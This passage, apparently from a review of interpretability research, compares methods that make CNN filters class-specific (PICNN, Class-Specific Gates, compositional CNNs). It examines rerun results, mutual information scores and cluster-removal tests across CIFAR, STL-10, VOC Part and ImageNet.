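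## How much entanglement remains after alignment

Training for class alignment reduces entanglement but doesn't remove it, and the amount left depends on the network, the number of classes and the measure. PICNN's results with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 are among the better ones, with a mutual information score at 75 per cent of the maximum. Guo and colleagues also retrained two older methods, the Class-Specific Gate and the compositional CNN, and both scored lower than an ordinary network.

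### Rerunning the Class-Specific Gate

Liang and colleagues found that their gates raised the mutual information score on CIFAR-10 from 0.1119 to 0.1603 without lowering accuracy. When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the gates, the score fell instead. They also used the six animals of Pascal VOC Part and STL-10, a ten-class dataset with only 5,000 training images:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Accuracy without the class's own cluster | Mutual information score |
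|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10, gates | 0.830 | 0.659 | 0.132 |
| VOC Part, standard | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.203 |
| VOC Part, gates | 0.781 | 0.666 | 0.148 |
| STL-10, standard | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.148 |
| STL-10, gates | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.115 |

The gated networks' accuracy was 12 points lower than the standard networks' on CIFAR-10, but less than one point lower on VOC Part and STL-10. Something may have gone wrong in the CIFAR-10 training, but that would not explain the lower mutual information scores on the other two datasets.

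Removing a class's own cluster lowered the gated networks' accuracy by between 12 and 19 points, while the standard networks, whose clusters were random, lost almost no accuracy. The gates therefore still tied classes to particular filters, as in Liang and colleagues' test with planes, even though the average filter carried less information about any one class.

However, those filters were far from sufficient. When the gated network used only the class's own cluster, its accuracy was 0.505 on CIFAR-10 and 0.373 on STL-10, so most classes still relied on filters outside their own cluster. Guo and colleagues also saw no significant difference between Grad-CAM heatmaps made from a gated cluster and those made from the remaining filters, though they show only a few example images.

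### Why the two results might differ

The two experiments differed in several ways that could affect the outcome:

| | Original experiment | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
| Filters in the gated layer | 64 | 128 |
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
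| Batch size | 256 | 128 |
| Epochs using the gates | One in three of 200 | Not stated |
| Limit on the gates | Density of at most 0.1 | Not stated |

The rerun uses the default settings that Guo and colleagues list for their experiments. They don't say whether they changed any of these settings for the gates, and the instructions in their code repository cover only the standard network and PICNN.

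Network size is a less likely explanation than it appears from the table. Liang and colleagues say they also trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 and that the results consistently supported their conclusion, but they give no figures.

Pretraining is a more plausible cause. When Liang and colleagues used a pretrained network for their own animal experiment, they froze its lower layers and trained without gates for ten epochs. They then used a learning rate of 0.00001 in standard epochs and 0.001 in gated ones. A rerun that used 0.001 throughout would have changed the pretrained weights much faster in the standard epochs. The timing of the accuracy test could also matter, because accuracy rises and falls as training alternates between the two paths, at least early on. But neither explains why accuracy held up on two of the three datasets.

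The choice of baseline also affects how well the gates appear to work. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks that Guo and colleagues tested had mutual information scores from 0.066 for a vision transformer to 0.208 for MobileNetV2. ResNet-18 scored 0.191 and ResNet-50 scored 0.115, so the gated ResNet-18, at 0.132, would have outscored a standard ResNet-50. Comparing scores across the two papers is less reliable, because Liang and colleagues reduce each feature map to its average and name the software that estimates the mutual information, while Guo and colleagues specify neither.

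The rerun is a reason to doubt that the gates reliably raise the mutual information score, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Guo and colleagues were presenting PICNN, a competing method, so they had more reason to tune it well than to tune the gates well. They also report one figure per network, without the variation between repeated runs.

### Rerunning the compositional CNN

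The compositional CNN had the lowest mutual information scores of the four ResNet-18 networks on every dataset:

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | Compositional accuracy | Standard score | Compositional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.191 | 0.067 |
| VOC Part | 0.782 | 0.754 | 0.203 | 0.140 |
| STL-10 | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.148 | 0.052 |

On CIFAR-10, it was the most accurate of the four networks, but its filters reached only 21 per cent of the ceiling. The classifier could evidently combine filters that each carried little information about the class.

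A low score is only weak evidence against this method, because Shen and colleagues designed the groups to represent parts and regions, which several classes can share. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they used the second loss, which ties groups to classes. They left out the two cluster accuracies for this network, saying that its filters are not class-specific.

### Results with 100 and 200 classes

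With ten classes or fewer, PICNN had little effect on accuracy. Guo and colleagues say that it was more accurate than the standard network in 14 of 21 experiments, but their tables contain 22 comparisons on the small datasets. PICNN was more accurate in 13 of these and tied in one, and its accuracy was never more than 1.7 points lower.

It did worse in both experiments with more classes, which used ResNet-18:

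| | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, PICNN | TinyImageNet, standard | TinyImageNet, PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all filters | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.619 | 0.555 |
| Own cluster only | 0.039 | 0.707 | 0.010 | 0.514 |
| All but own cluster | 0.753 | 0.131 | 0.619 | 0.082 |
| Mutual information score | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Share of ceiling | 36% | 46% | 32% | 54% |

PICNN lost 3.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 6.4 on TinyImageNet, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the method does not compromise a network's accuracy holds only for the smaller datasets. A shortage of filters is unlikely to be the reason, because they give 12.8 filters per class as their general setting, which would mean 1,280 filters for CIFAR-100 and 2,560 for TinyImageNet.

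The mutual information scores are easier to interpret when compared with an idealised filter. If a filter is active for every image of m classes and silent for all others, and the C classes are equally common, its mutual information with any one of the m classes is

MI = H(1/C) − (m/C)·H(1/m)

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no indicator that is "yes" with probability p. For CIFAR-100 and m = 8, this gives 0.0560 − 0.0301 = 0.026 nats, which is PICNN's score. The standard network's score corresponds to a filter for about 14 classes. On TinyImageNet, the equivalent figures are about 27 classes for the standard network and seven for PICNN. On CIFAR-10, PICNN's score of 0.243 lies between the 0.325 of a one-class filter and the 0.186 of a two-class filter.

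Real filters may get these scores in other ways, for example by responding to only one class but missing many of its images. Either way, the average filter is far from identifying one class when there are 100 or more.

The cluster accuracies look much better. PICNN classified nearly as many images correctly with only the class's own cluster as with the whole layer, and very few without that cluster. The 0.082 accuracy that remains on TinyImageNet without the cluster may even overstate how well the other filters classify images. PICNN chooses clusters according to the network's prediction, and it apparently removes them in the same way. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog and the dog cluster is then removed, the prediction may change to "cat" and count as correct. The network misclassified 44.5 per cent of the images to begin with, so such cases could account for much of the remaining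 accuracy.

### The gates on ImageNet

Liang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with gates on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 0.6784, almost two percentage points below the standard network's 0.6976, although they describe their networks' accuracy overall as comparable to ordinary training or slightly better.

The trained gate matrix had a density of 0.0016, far below the limit of 0.1. Liang and colleagues attribute this to their training procedure, which rescales the gates when there are many classes. With 512 filters and 1,000 classes, the gates add up to about 819, so more than 150 classes had no fully open gate. The network uses every filter when it classifies a new image, so it presumably recognises many of those classes through filters that the matrix mainly assigns to other classes.

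The ImageNet mutual information scores, 0.6259 with gates and 0.5514 without, exceed the measure's ceiling of about 0.008 nats. Measuring in bits would raise the ceiling only to 0.011. The paper and its appendix describe no separate calculation for ImageNet, and the instructions in Liang and colleagues' code repository mention only the VOC Part experiments.

Two changes to the calculation could produce scores of this size. The researchers may have measured each filter's mutual information with the full class label, which can be as high as ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, instead of with a yes-or-no indicator for one class. Or they may have sampled equal numbers of images from inside and outside each class, which would raise the ceiling to ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Both explanations are guesses, and the mistake could be in the calculation or in its description. The gates may well have made the filters more informative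 about classes on ImageNet, but the scores don't show how much entanglement remained, and comparing them with PICNN's scores on other datasets would be unreliable.

### Recognising a class without its own filters

If a network keeps recognising dogs after losing its dog cluster, other filters must also carry enough information about dogs. Guo and colleagues ran this test on six architectures trained with PICNN. The last two columns come from the part of their table labelled PASCAL VOC Part:

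| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Own cluster removed | Mutual information score | "VOC Part" accuracy | Own cluster removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.905 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.821 | 0.432 |
| VGG-11 | 0.915 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.840 | 0.346 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.951 | 0.333 | 0.243 | 0.800 | 0.639 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.956 | 0.380 | 0.253 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.956 | 0.403 | 0.261 | 0.928 | 0.844 |
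| DenseNet-121 | 0.957 | 0.462 | 0.257 | 0.917 | 0.763 |

AlexNet and VGG-11 relied heavily on their clusters, but EfficientNet-B0 relied on them very little on the second dataset, where it kept 93 per cent of its accuracy after the cluster for the class was removed. Its mutual information score on that dataset had risen from 0.165 to 0.253, so someone who saw only the score would have concluded that PICNN had worked well.

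The dataset label is doubtful. ResNet-18 was more accurate in the STL-10 columns than in the VOC Part columns, but the other five networks were 9 to 19 points more accurate in the VOC Part columns. Guo and colleagues may have swapped the two datasets for some networks. If so, 0.873 belongs to STL-10. The swap would not affect the evidence of redundancy, but it would change how the score should be interpreted, because 0.253 is 78 per cent of the maximum for ten classes and 56 per cent of the maximum for six equally common ones.

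Guo and colleagues discuss this problem only for DenseNet-121. They suggest that its many connections between layers bring low-level patterns into the last convolutional layer, making the filters harder to sort by class. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 lack such dense connections and kept even more of their accuracy on the second dataset.

Accuracy after removal also depends on cluster size. Removing half of a layer would damage most networks, however entangled their filters were, and PICNN's loss has no term that keeps clusters small. In the standard DenseNet-121, removing a random cluster lowered accuracy from 0.918 to 0.714 on the second dataset, a larger drop than removing a learned cluster caused in PICNN. Keeping only the random clusters gave an accuracy of 0.917, so they probably contained an unusually large share of the useful filters.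 Removal accuracies would be easier to compare if researchers always reported how many filters they removed.

### When the measures disagree

The clearest disagreement comes from an experiment on PICNN's random draws. Guo and colleagues replaced the Bernoulli sampling with Gumbel-Softmax, the alternative they had decided against, and retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | Gumbel-Softmax | Bernoulli sampling |
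|---|---|---|
| All filters | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| Own cluster only | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| All but own cluster | 0.910 | 0.333 |
| Mutual information score | 0.240 | 0.243 |

Three of the four measures were almost the same with Gumbel-Softmax as with Bernoulli sampling. But without the cluster for an image's class, the network recognised 91 per cent of images with Gumbel-Softmax and 33 per cent with Bernoulli sampling. Guo and colleagues suggest that the random noise in Gumbel-Softmax affects the result, but they don't explain why it affects only this measure.

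Duplicate filters would produce this pattern. Suppose a layer has ten identical filters, each with an activation of 5 for every dog and 0 for everything else, and a classifier weight of 1 for dogs. The cluster contains only one of them. The dog score is 50 with all the filters, 5 with the cluster alone and 45 without it, so the network recognises dogs in all three cases. Every filter has the highest possible mutual information. Only the removal test shows that the cluster is missing nine of the ten dog filters.

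The two measures rank the six architectures in nearly opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, networks with higher mutual information scores also recognised more images without the class's own cluster (rank correlation 0.89). This may be because more accurate networks have more filters that are informative about each class, which raises the score and creates more duplicates. Six networks are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a network can score highly without having separate clusters.

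The measures can also disagree in the other direction. For VGG-11 in the STL-10 columns, PICNN lowered accuracy without the class's own cluster from 0.697 to 0.316, but the mutual information score also fell, from 0.142 to 0.131. Guo and colleagues overlook this case when they write that PICNN improved all three interpretability measures for every network except DenseNet-121 on VOC Part. Results for their vision transformer were also mixed. PICNN raised its accuracy with only the class's own cluster from 0.242 to 0.746, close to the 0.802 it reached with all clusters, but its mutual information score was still only 30 per cent of the maximum.

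The mutual information score is the measure to use for inferring a class from one active filter. Someone who wants to delete a class, or be sure that a cluster contains all of the network's information about that class, needs the removal test.

### Earlier layers

None of these results measures entanglement below the layer the method trains. Liang and colleagues observe that all the convolutional layers contribute to the mixing in the last one, and they expect the gated loss to adjust the lower layers so that the last layer separates the classes. A network could do this and still share most of its earlier filters across classes. In that case, the final filters would show which class the network predicted but little of how it computed that prediction.

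Both methods' developers argue, reasonably, that filters in early layers detect simple patterns that don't belong to any class. But this doesn't settle at which layer filters should become class-specific, and the layers between the early edge detectors and the final filters have had little testing.

*Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) takes the opposite approach and assigns every filter in every learned layer to a class, which stays fixed while training changes the weights. With C classes and n filters per class, a layer has C × n output channels. Each filter still receives input from all the channels in the layer below, so a dog filter can use the output of a cat filter. The assignments therefore don't guarantee that each filter responds only to its class, and the filters' responses would still need measuring.

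### Shared features and backgrounds

The mutual information score also counts useful sharing as entanglement. If every filter in a CIFAR-10 network responded perfectly to one feature that exactly two classes had in common, the layer would score 0.186, slightly less than Guo and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a filter that responded to every image of one of the dataset's 20 super-classes, such as fish, would score 0.031. That is higher than PICNN's average of 0.026, even though the filter would respond to five classes. A low score may therefore mean that filters mix unrelated classes, respond to features that classes rightly share, or respond unreliably, and the score cannot distinguish between these cases.

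Whether a shared filter is a fault depends partly on the purpose. Liang and colleagues would not want to remove all sharing, because shared filters show which classes are alike. But sharing interferes with editing. In early tests, when Chouman and colleagues tried to turn a dog into a cat, the probability of "dog" sometimes went up.

Backgrounds cause the opposite problem, because a filter can look class-specific without responding to the object. Suppose a sky filter is active for 80 per cent of the plane images in CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent of the others. The filter's mutual information with "plane" is 0.113 nats, about the same as the average filter in Liang and colleagues' ordinary network. The gates could assign it to planes, and removing it might well reduce accuracy on planes. It would then pass every test that uses only class labels.

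Guo and colleagues' heatmaps show that PICNN's clusters mostly did not respond to grass. This is somewhat reassuring, but grass appears behind several of the six animals, so it does little to identify which one is in the picture. Planes and ships would be a harder test because they usually appear against sky and water. Researchers could cover the background, as Huang and colleagues did with bird photographs, and check whether the clusters for those classes still respond.

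### Whether people can use the filters

Guo and colleagues define interpretability as the match between filters and class-level concepts that people can understand, but all their measures are automatic. Neither they nor Liang and colleagues asked people to use the filters. The automatic measures show whether a filter or cluster is tied to the class "dog", but not whether a person looking at it could tell what it had detected in a photograph, or notice that the network had relied on a lead or a kennel.

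In their 2025 survey, Ji and colleagues give a related warning about networks that produce explanations as part of their predictions. Adding a structure to show how much each feature contributes does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful. Without further constraints, they may reflect accidental correlations or complicated interactions between features, which may make the explanations unstable. A gate matrix or a table of cluster probabilities could have the same weakness, because both reflect what helped to reduce a training loss.

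In a direct test, researchers could give people the filters assigned to a class and ask them to predict the network's mistakes on new images, or to find a shortcut the researchers had planted in the training data. They would need to include an ordinary network for comparison, because participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study did well even with ordinary units.
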